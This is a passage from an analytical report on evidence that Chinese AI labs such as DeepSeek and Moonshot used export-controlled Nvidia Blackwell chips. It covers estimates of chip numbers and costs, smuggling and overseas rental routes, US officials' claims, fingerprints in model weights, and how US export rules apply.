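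The size of V4 doesn't rule out training on Hopper instead of Blackwell. By the same formula, training on H800s would take about 7.8 million GPU-hours for V4-Pro and about 2 million for V4-Flash. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 could have supplied that in about six and a half months. V4 came out 16 months after V3, though DeepSeek would have needed some of that time to design the new models and presumably had other uses for the chips.

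### The figure of 12,000 chips

Antipov reported a higher total on 16 November, writing that the five runs needed about 12,000 chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. He gives about 4,500 for Kimi K3 and about 3,000 for V4-Pro. He attributes all these figures to DePue, but they don't appear in the main findings or the table that Unemployment Labs publishes, and no other article seems to give them.

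The two sets of figures can't both be correct sums of the same best estimates. Antipov's numbers for K3 and V4-Pro leave 4,500 of the 12,000 chips for the other three models, but the published table gives those three 2,600 to 3,750. The published best estimates add up to at most 9,250 chips, and K3 accounts for more than half of the 2,750-chip difference.

Antipov most likely saw another version of the report, or a later part of it with a separate calculation. The two titles in circulation suggest that the report was revised, and so does Unemployment Labs' description of the preview image as a table of ten models, since the table in the report lists eleven.

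Small changes to the assumptions would produce Antipov's numbers. With utilization at 25% instead of 35%, a two-month training run for V4-Pro would take about 3,000 chips. At the same utilization, training K3 would take about 4,500 if Moonshot used 23 trillion tokens. This is only a reconstruction. The figures may not be DePue's, and if they are, he may have arrived at them in some other way.

A second possible reason for the gap is that DePue's ranges extend much further above the best estimates than below them. K3's range, for example, reaches 5,000 chips above its best estimate but only 1,000 below it. The average of such a range is higher than its most likely value, so the expected total for five models is higher than the sum of the five best estimates. If each range covers 90% of the probability and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected total is about 10,700 chips.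 This could explain part of the gap, but not Antipov's higher figures for individual models.

It also explains why a range of 7,000 to 22,000 can be narrower than the 2,600 to 27,000 in the table. Reaching either end of the wider range would require all five estimates to be too high or all five to be too low. If the errors are partly independent, some will cancel out.

For now, 6,600 to 9,250 chips is the better-supported total, because Unemployment Labs published the components and the method. The figure of 12,000 is compatible with the uncertainty but should be attributed to Antipov. Both totals add up the chips used in each training run, so they could exceed the number of separate chips if, for example, two companies rented the same cluster one after the other.

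### What the chips would cost

DePue values the chips at about $70,000 each. He bases this on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,400 per chip. The total probably includes servers and networking, so the per-chip figure is closer to the price of an installed chip than of the chip alone. A smaller company may also pay a different price, particularly if it buys through intermediaries.

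| Number of chips | Cost at $70,000 each |
| --- | --- |
| 2,600 (bottom of the added ranges) | $182 million |
| 6,600 (lower best estimate) | $462 million |
| 9,250 (upper best estimate) | $648 million |
| 12,000 (Antipov's total) | $840 million |
| 27,000 (top of the added ranges) | $1.89 billion |

Unemployment Labs puts the total cost of the five clusters at more than half a billion dollars. That would take at least 7,143 chips, so the figure holds for most of the best-estimate range but not for its lower end. Antipov also puts the cost at more than half a billion, but his 12,000 chips would cost $840 million, which suggests that his chip total and cost come from different calculations.

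Unemployment Labs estimates the cost of the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million. Emergent wrongly applies this amount to each company. MiniMax's 500 to 600 chips would cost only $35 million to $42 million.

The firmest inputs are the active weight counts that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published for their models and the token counts that DeepSeek has published. The other companies' token counts, the utilization and the length of every run are guesses, and the price comes from someone else's purchase. According to Owen, DePue's report states plainly that confidence in its chip numbers is low, and Antipov adds that this applies to the cost estimates as well.

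DePue also writes that the companies' total spending on export-controlled GPUs is "likely in the billions of dollars", because his estimates cover only the final training runs. Companies also need chips for experiments, failed runs, post-training and serving customers. At $70,000 each, $2 billion would buy about 28,600 chips, three to four times as many as his best estimates for the five runs. The companies may well have that many, but neither the fingerprints nor the training calculation shows it.

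These amounts are all purchase prices. A company that rented its chips would have paid far less for a single run. At an assumed rent of $4 per GPU-hour, V4-Pro's 3.1 million GPU-hours would cost about $12 million. Buying 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the same run would cost $140 million to $175 million.

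## How Chinese companies can reach Blackwell chips

A company can use Blackwell chips without owning them or having them in China. The main routes differ in who owns the chips and where they are located.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Where they stand | Reported example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggling | A Chinese company, reseller or leasing firm | China | A Blackwell rack in a Shanghai data centre |
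| Purchase abroad | A foreign subsidiary or an intermediary | Outside China | Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia |
| Renting | A cloud or data-centre company | Usually a third country | Moonshot's overseas computing |

The routes can overlap. For example, an AI lab might rent smuggled chips from a firm in Shanghai, or an intermediary might buy chips for a site in Malaysia and later send some of them to China.

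### Smuggling into China

The most specific smuggling allegation against any of DePue's four companies is The Information's December 2025 report that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips from equipment that smugglers had dismantled abroad. Nvidia called this far-fetched, and Jensen Huang once claimed that its Blackwell racks were too big to smuggle. A GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell GPUs, stands about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Business Times. But the GPUs sit in removable trays, four to a tray, so smugglers wouldn't have to move a rack in one piece.

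Huang has since changed his account. After more than 11 hours of questioning by House lawmakers, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company didn't know, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". These statements concern smuggling in general and don't confirm the story about DeepSeek.

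Bloomberg's evidence from Shanghai is more concrete because it comes from loan documents. In November 2026, the company Shanghai Shuoyao offered hardware as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million). A serial number in the filings identified a GB300 NVL72 rack at the Yangtze River Delta Project data centre. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

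*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. This does not identify who brought the rack to China. At DePue's price of $70,000 per chip, 72 chips would cost about $5 million, so Shuoyao either paid a large markup or pledged other equipment too.

If the description in Kezhan's filing was accurate, at least one machine of the 152-SM type was in China before February 2026, the latest likely start for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, neither filing connects the hardware to any of the four AI companies, and the known quantity is tiny compared with what a training run needs. One rack has enough memory to initialize any of the six models, but it would take almost five years to supply the 3.1 million GPU-hours estimated for V4-Pro.

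In a much larger smuggling case, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, summarizes the case in its smuggling estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026), and converts the $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s.

The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of those servers in China, all from April and May 2025. Prosecutors infer that most of the rest went there too, because the front company could not store or use so many machines. These are allegations, but they suggest that smugglers were moving thousands of Blackwell chips a year before DePue's six models began to appear.

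A Chinese AI lab could have bought Blackwell chips from a domestic reseller without smuggling them itself or knowing how they entered the country. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and there is an established market for them. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times described the B200 in mid-2025 as the most sought-after chip there and widely available. The newspaper estimated that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled AI chips was sold between April and July that year.

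### Megaspeed and related companies

It can be hard to tell smuggling from a purchase abroad, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The US nonprofit C4ADS (2026) puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion through 2025 and describes an opaque network of owners who may have ties to China.

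The suspicion rests mainly on about 50,000 missing GPUs. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the missing GPUs were B200s. That would be about 40,000 chips, more than four times the highest of DePue's best estimates for all five training runs.

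A chip missing from a catalogue isn't necessarily in China. It might have been in transit or storage, or Megaspeed might have sold it to a customer elsewhere. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Even if that is true, the count would not include any chips that never reached one of Megaspeed's sites. To establish whether there are any, Nvidia or investigators would have to trace the serial numbers of everything the company imported.

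On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy American technology (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that the department added at the same time. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven were diverting advanced chips or would do so, but did not say that any diversion had occurred.

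Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says Alice Huang has had no role there since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Shuoyao, the firm that pledged the Shanghai rack, calls its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", Stan reports.

The network's reported link to DeepSeek is the most relevant to the fingerprints. Companies tied to Alice Huang invested in DeepSeek and promised it Nvidia chips, according to The Information's *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*, a November 2026 article that cites three people with direct knowledge of the matter and calls the investments recent. The promise doesn't show that DeepSeek received the chips. If they were due after the investments, they probably came too late for the V4 models, which DeepSeek released in April. The report would then matter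 more for DeepSeek's next models than for the ones DePue examined.

Reuters examined a Chinese registry of property used to secure loans and found up to $270 million worth of AI servers and modules listed by companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) notes that the filings don't show that the servers contained banned chips or how they entered China.

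One entry from 2024 lists 128 servers with eight GPUs each, or 1,024 chips, and gives their combined computing power as 989 petaflops (989 million billion operations per second). That is about 970 trillion operations per second per chip, which is close to Nvidia's 16-bit rating for Hopper and less than half its rating for Blackwell. Blackwell chips were also barely available in 2024. These servers were therefore almost certainly Hopper machines, so not all of the $270 million is evidence of access to Blackwell.

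### Chips that stay abroad

Chinese companies can use chips that a subsidiary or intermediary buys for a data centre outside China. Their engineers can connect to the chips over a network or travel to the data centre. In March 2025, Chinese engineers travelled to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and used Nvidia chips in data centres there, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report.

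The same company had worked this way before, through a subsidiary registered in Singapore that signed the rental agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports that when Singapore began to scrutinize the chip trade more closely, the Malaysian operator asked its client to register in Malaysia instead.

In this example the subsidiary rented all its chips, which requires much less money upfront than buying them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an index that put the price of a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026. At that price, V4-Pro's main run would cost about $24 million, a small fraction of what it would cost to buy the chips.

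Many of the reported overseas sites are in Malaysia, especially in the southern state of Johor, next to Singapore. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by China Money Network, gave Johor as an example of where a chip could be while "a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

The Wall Street Journal report that DePue used for his price estimate described about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That is roughly four to five times the number of chips in DePue's best estimates for the five training runs combined. ByteDance isn't one of his four companies, but the report shows that a Chinese company could plan to use Blackwell on this scale without bringing the chips to China.

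In another example, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. The Malaysian group YTL owned the site. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) identifies Speedmatrix as a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, and it is one of the seven companies the US blacklisted in November. The customer in such an arrangement can use the chips itself or rent them out again.

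Alibaba also sells computing power to other Chinese companies. According to an August 2026 press report, Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba. If 15% of them were Blackwell chips of the right type, they would have been enough to meet DePue's best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 for Kimi K3. This report and the Speedmatrix report don't establish that Moonshot trained K3 in Johor, because Alibaba has data centres in many places and the two reports may concern different chips.

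The evidence that Moonshot depends on overseas chips in general is better. The company rents the computing power for its models and gives priority to foreign providers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses access to those providers.

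The six-month interval fits the releases of K2, K2.5 and K3. A company that expects to lose at least six months must be doing much of its work on those machines. Renting is therefore the most likely route for K3, which also fits the White House claim that Moonshot had gained access to Nvidia chips in Thailand. However, the Reuters report describes the company's position in November, and Moonshot had initialized K3 by about May.

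Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, may be in a similar position. One of Reuters' sources said the new US limits on overseas computing could delay Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027. Zhipu's newest readable model has a Hopper fingerprint, but the company apparently now uses advanced American chips abroad. Some of those chips may be Blackwell, and the Hopper fingerprint doesn't rule this out because it comes from an older model.

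The reaction to the November rules also suggests that Chinese customers were important to the region's data centres. According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips would then never be exported.

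### How many chips are involved

Nobody has a complete count for any of these routes. The estimates below measure different things, so they can't be added together. They come from Epoch AI's smuggling study and *Geopolitics of AI*, the blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one.

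| Source | What it measures | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese records of server imports from Malaysia, minus Malaysian records of exports, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues | Suspected AI servers in trade records, 2026 | At least $11 billion |
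| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Computing power Chinese companies could be reaching through the cloud | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI reached its estimate of 660,000 by combining two calculations. The first started from allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered this total to account for false reports and chips that never arrived in China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the estimated number of resellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

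The weakest input is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates. Agreement between the two methods adds only a little support, because both draw partly on the same news reports and their ranges are wide.

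Epoch AI estimates that about 466,000 physical chips were smuggled into China over two years, 280,000 of them in 2025. It assumes that roughly half of the 2025 chips, about 140,000, were Blackwell. DePue's best estimates for the five training runs total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, which would be 5% to 7% of that. The low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 would still mean 55,000 Blackwell chips, twice the sum of the high ends of DePue's ranges. If these estimates are even roughly right, China had enough smuggled Blackwell chips to train all the models.

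The Malaysian figure comes from a simpler comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the $3.2 billion gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At DePue's price of $70,000 per chip, $3.2 billion would buy about 46,000 Blackwell chips, though customs records don't identify the chip type.

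Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. China counts a server as Taiwanese if it was made there, even if it arrives through Malaysia, while Taiwan records the first country it ships the server to. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

Their stronger argument is that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary machines. This is good evidence that many contained AI chips, but weaker evidence that those chips were Blackwell, because the Hopper servers in the Shanghai registry were also worth up to $450,000 each. The US also loosened its restrictions on the H200 in 2026, so some of the expensive servers in that year's figures may have been legal imports.

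At about 2 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts of electricity would power about 750,000 Blackwell chips, or around a million Hopper chips, which use less power. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000, which only runs to the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues base their figure on the difference between chips shipped and chips installed in known data centres, and on private sources that outsiders can't check.

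Renting is even harder to measure because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they sell to Chinese customers. The blog post therefore had to start from the world's total stock and estimate how much might be left after other customers had taken their share, which is why its range is so wide. US-based cloud providers own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, so even a small share rented to Chinese customers would be large compared with the smuggling estimates.

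ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, domestic production and an estimate for Western cloud services. A second calculation, based on how much computing power Chinese AI companies seem to need, gave 2.8 million. Its author admits it involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

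### Why the fingerprints fit every route

A B200 leaves the same layout whether it is in Shanghai or Johor, and regardless of who owns or rents it. DePue's report therefore shouldn't change how likely smuggling seems relative to renting.

The fingerprint is also set only once, when the model is initialized. A company could initialize a model in Malaysia and bring the weights home on a hard drive, as the engineers in 2025 planned to do with their finished models. The weights would keep the Blackwell layout even if the company did the rest of the work on other chips in China.

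The layout can sometimes rule out a particular shipment. If the missing Megaspeed chips were all B200s or Hopper chips, they couldn't have initialized Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because these models have the 152-SM layout of the GB200 and GB300. But the layout can't rule out smuggling in general, since the Supermicro case involves B200s and the Shanghai filings describe a GB200 and a GB300. Chips with either layout can also be rented, and DePue rented a GB200 to test Kimi K3.

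The outside reports point mainly to smuggling for DeepSeek and mainly to renting for Moonshot. No comparable report appears to exist on how MiniMax or Ant Group got access. A company may also have used more than one route. DeepSeek's two V4 models have different Blackwell layouts, so the company could have initialized one on smuggled chips in China and the other on rented chips abroad.

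## US government claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot beside the fingerprints

US officials had publicly accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Blackwell chips before DePue published. An anonymous official accused DeepSeek in February 2026, and a White House official made a similar claim about Moonshot in July. Both also said where some of the chips were, which a fingerprint cannot reveal.

### The February claim about DeepSeek

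A senior Trump administration official told Reuters on 23 February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). DeepSeek was expected to release the model as early as the following week. The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The US government also believed that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips.

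The official was firm about the chip generation but less certain about the location. A later Reuters story in Virginia Business mentions only "a cluster in mainland China" and says DeepSeek "may seek to remove" the indicators.

The official gave no evidence and declined to say how the government got the information or how DeepSeek obtained the chips. Reuters nevertheless called the statement a "confirmation", because The Information had reported in December that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Outsiders can't tell whether the government had separate intelligence or relied on some of the same people as The Information.

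The model was almost certainly V4, although DeepSeek didn't release it until April.

### Kratsios's statement about Moonshot

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X on 22 July, six days after the company announced Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand" and that the purpose was "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, or training its own model on their outputs.

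Kratsios didn't say where the acquired servers were, or who owned the chips in Thailand. Some news reports treated them as the same hardware. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* says Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. *U.S. Accuses Moonshot AI of Using Restricted NVIDIA Chips, Stealing IP*, on the technology site Techstrong, adds that Moonshot used them remotely to train K3. In the passages the press quoted, Kratsios did not mention remote use, and he named K3 only in connection with distillation.

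He published no evidence, as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) points out. According to Owen, TechCrunch later wrote that he had cited US intelligence sources.

That same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, said it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips. The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* (2026) attributes this to a BIS spokesperson. Kratsios was therefore stating as fact something that BIS was still investigating.

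### Replies from the companies, China and outside experts

Few of the replies addressed the chips. In February, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to the "expansive use of export controls", but Reuters quotes no denial that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips.

In July, neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. An embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Taken literally, that covers the chips too, but Liu went on to talk about intellectual property and China's achievements in AI. Five days after Kratsios's post, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce rejected American accusations, saying they "lack any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry was answering a question about distillation and possible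 sanctions, and did not mention chips.

ChinaTechNews covers the response of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, under the heading "Nvidia's dissent". Huang disagreed about policy, calling open models like Kimi "excellent" and arguing that shutting China out would push it to develop its own technology. The article doesn't quote him denying that Moonshot had the chips.

The outside experts whom journalists quoted mostly took the claims as true. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that the February claim showed the danger of exporting any AI chips to China. Saif Khan, who also worked on the council under Biden, told Reuters that relying on "smuggled Blackwells" showed how few chips China could make itself. The official had not said that DeepSeek's chips were smuggled, though that would be the obvious explanation if they were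 in Inner Mongolia. In July, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said it was "well known" that China used American computing power at home and abroad. None of the three offered independent evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### Comparing the claims with the fingerprints

The table compares each claim with DePue's readings for the models it most likely concerned.

| Point | Official on DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 readings | Kratsios on Moonshot | Kimi K3 reading |
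| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Blackwell, type not given | V4-Flash: B200 or B300; V4-Pro: GB200 or GB300 | GB300 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Model | Latest model, not named | V4-Flash and V4-Pro | "Its AI models" | K3 |
| Use | Training | Initialization | "Likely" training | Initialization |
| Date | By 23 February 2026 | No date in the weights | By 22 July 2026 | No date in the weights |
| Place | Probably Inner Mongolia | No information | Thailand, for some chips | No information |
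| Manner of access | Not given | No information | Acquired servers; used chips in Thailand | No information |

For both DeepSeek and Moonshot, the fingerprints match the chip generation in the government's claims. The match is more secure for DeepSeek, because DePue has ruled out AMD chips for V4-Flash. But the official did not say which type of Blackwell chip was used, so either layout would have fitted the claim.

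Kratsios was more specific. K3's 152-SM reading fits the GB300 and GB200 equally well and rules out the B200 and B300 as the chips that generated its starting values. DePue hasn't excluded AMD for K3.

The dates are also compatible, but they come from the release announcements, not the fingerprints. If the official was right that DeepSeek had already trained the model by 23 February, a V4-Pro run of at least two months must have started by late December 2025, about two months earlier than the latest start implied by the April release. A start by late December also fits The Information's December report.

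The different layouts of the two V4 models slightly complicate the claim about Inner Mongolia. Both types of Blackwell system could have been at the same data centre, or DeepSeek could have started one of the models elsewhere. Neither possibility contradicts the official, who spoke of only one model.

If the "technical indicators" included traces in the weights, DeepSeek left very clear ones in V4-Flash. It released the model with 469 unused vocabulary rows, most of which still match their starting values exactly, though it could easily have overwritten them with new random numbers without affecting the model's normal use. DeepSeek may not have known that anyone could read these traces. The official may instead have meant more obvious signs, such as references to hardware in the code or documentation. DeepSeek's silence about V4's training chips would fit that reading, but such silence is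 common.

### Other accounts of Moonshot's chips

In July 2026, The Information gave a different account of where Moonshot trained K3. According to Ferreira's summary, Moonshot used two Chinese firms that had Blackwell chips in their own data centres. Neither firm had enough for the whole job, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across several data centres.

The two accounts suggest different chips. Eight-chip Blackwell servers normally contain B200s or B300s, whereas GB200s and GB300s usually come in 72-chip racks. K3's fingerprint of 152 SMs therefore fits the chips Kratsios named better than it fits The Information's description.

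Still, Moonshot could have initialized K3 on a GB300 system and then done much of the training on eight-chip servers. The small Blackwell component in Kimi K2.7-Code shows that the company was also using B200s or B300s by June. Kratsios and The Information may each have described part of Moonshot's computing.

Two days before DePue's report, Bloomberg published evidence of a server rental inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that loan documents described an August deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. The contract was worth 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated was about 350% above the going rate in the US.

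Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin, the company that owns the servers. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers.

Even if the documents are accurate, those servers could not have initialized K3. Moonshot had already released the model by August, and a B300 would have left the 148-SM layout. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would also have covered only 256 chips, about a tenth of what DePue estimates K3 needed. Moonshot could have used the servers for later work on K3.1-Pro without changing that model's fingerprint.

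In November, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the US announced its new rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal shows Moonshot was looking for Blackwell capacity outside China, which makes Kratsios's claim about Thailand more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

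### How much the fingerprints corroborate

The officials could not have based their claims on these fingerprints. DeepSeek published V4's weights about two months after the official spoke to Reuters, and Moonshot published K3's a few days after Kratsios's post. K2.7-Code was already available, but its Blackwell component matches the B200 or B300, not the GB300 that Kratsios named.

DePue knew about the allegations. They may have influenced which models he examined, but not how well the held-out weights matched. The fingerprints are therefore much better corroboration than a second anonymous official, who might have been repeating the same intelligence.

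The fingerprints corroborate the official's claim about DeepSeek more directly than Kratsios's claim about Moonshot. The dispute over DeepSeek was whether it had used Blackwell for its new model, and both V4 models have Blackwell fingerprints. Initializing a model on Blackwell doesn't prove that it was trained there, but it makes the official's account considerably more likely. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had GB300s, and K3's fingerprint can't distinguish those from GB200s. If the two Blackwell layouts had seemed equally likely beforehand, the reading of 152 would raise the probability that Moonshot had initialized K3 on a GB200 or GB300 from 50% to nearly 100%.

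Being right about DeepSeek's chip generation should add little to an official's credibility about the chips' location, because The Information had already reported that the company was using Blackwell chips. An official could have repeated that report without knowing anything about Inner Mongolia. The evidence for Inner Mongolia and Thailand is still mainly officials' statements.

### If the models had read as Hopper

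A test is more convincing if it could have gone against the claim. Suppose companies start a share s of their models on one chip generation and do the main training on the other. If Hopper and Blackwell are the only options and DePue's method reads the layout correctly, a reading changes the odds that Blackwell did the main training as follows:

```
after a Blackwell reading: odds × (1 − s) / s
after a Hopper reading:    odds × s / (1 − s)
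```

The table shows results for s at 12%, the rough upper limit from the 24 models with disclosed hardware, and at 30%, which allows for more frequent changes at companies that have both generations.

| Confidence in the claim beforehand | Share of models that change chips (s) | After a Blackwell reading | After a Hopper reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
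| 80% | 12% | 97% | 35% |
| 80% | 30% | 90% | 63% |

At a 12% error rate, a Blackwell reading would raise a person's confidence in the official's claim about DeepSeek from 80% to 97%. A Hopper reading would have lowered it to 35%.

The table probably overstates how much a Hopper fingerprint would weaken the US government's claims, because it assumes that models move to older chips as often as to newer ones. Companies have more reason to move a model to newer chips, as Moonshot did with K2.7-Code. They also build new models on old weights, which is why Kimi K2.5 kept the Hopper fingerprint of K2. Reused weights would have been a less convincing explanation for a Hopper fingerprint in V4, because its two models differ in size from V3 and DeepSeek would have had to create most of their weights anew.

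A Hopper reading for K3 would have weakened Kratsios's claim much less. He didn't specify which models Moonshot had trained on GB300s and said only that training was the likely purpose. Moonshot could have started K3 on Hopper and used GB300s for experiments, later training or its next model. The reading would have been stronger evidence against the news reports that said Moonshot had trained K3 on GB300s.

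If DePue had found no fingerprint in V4 at all, that would have been almost no evidence for or against the February claim. The official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove the signs, but a long random seed or initialization on a CPU would also have left no fingerprint.

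## Whether export rules were broken

A Chinese company could have trained a model on thousands of Blackwell chips without anyone breaking US law. Until 19 November 2026, the US rules governed who received a chip and where it went, but mostly didn't cover people who used one over a network. Whether anyone broke the rules therefore depends on who received the chips and where they went, and a model's weights contain no information about either.

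### What counts as a violation

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These apply to Nvidia's chips even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, because the EAR cover foreign-made products that depend on certain American technology. The rules still apply however many times a chip is resold.

A basic violation of the EAR occurs when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a controlled item without a licence required for its destination or recipient. An export takes the item out of the United States, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or use within the same foreign country.

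| Element | What investigators would have to show | Evidence from the fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | The chip is on the US control list | Strong |
| Act | Someone exported, re-exported or transferred it | None |
| Destination or recipient | It went to China, or to a company based there | None |
| No licence | Nobody had obtained the required licence | None |
| Knowledge, for some charges | The accused knew the relevant facts or ignored clear signs | None |

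The fingerprint is good evidence that a controlled chip was used, even for the five models for which DePue hasn't excluded AMD, because the MI300X is controlled too. A Hopper fingerprint would be weaker evidence because the H100 and H800 have the same layout. Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H100 to China, but didn't need one for the H800 until the US tightened its rules in late 2023.

The fingerprint also indicates that a Chinese company used the chip. But a company can use a chip without being its recipient, and before November 2026 whether a supplier needed a licence often depended on that difference.

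No licence for Blackwell has been reported, but one could exist, because BIS normally keeps individual licences confidential. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some less powerful chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the chips that benefited.

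BIS can fine an exporter for an unlicensed shipment even if the exporter made an honest mistake. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a person deliberately avoids finding out.

An AI company that never shipped a chip could still violate General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service a controlled item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it.

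### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four situations before 19 November 2026, assuming that nobody had a licence.

| Case | Who broke the rules in supplying the chips | Position of the AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
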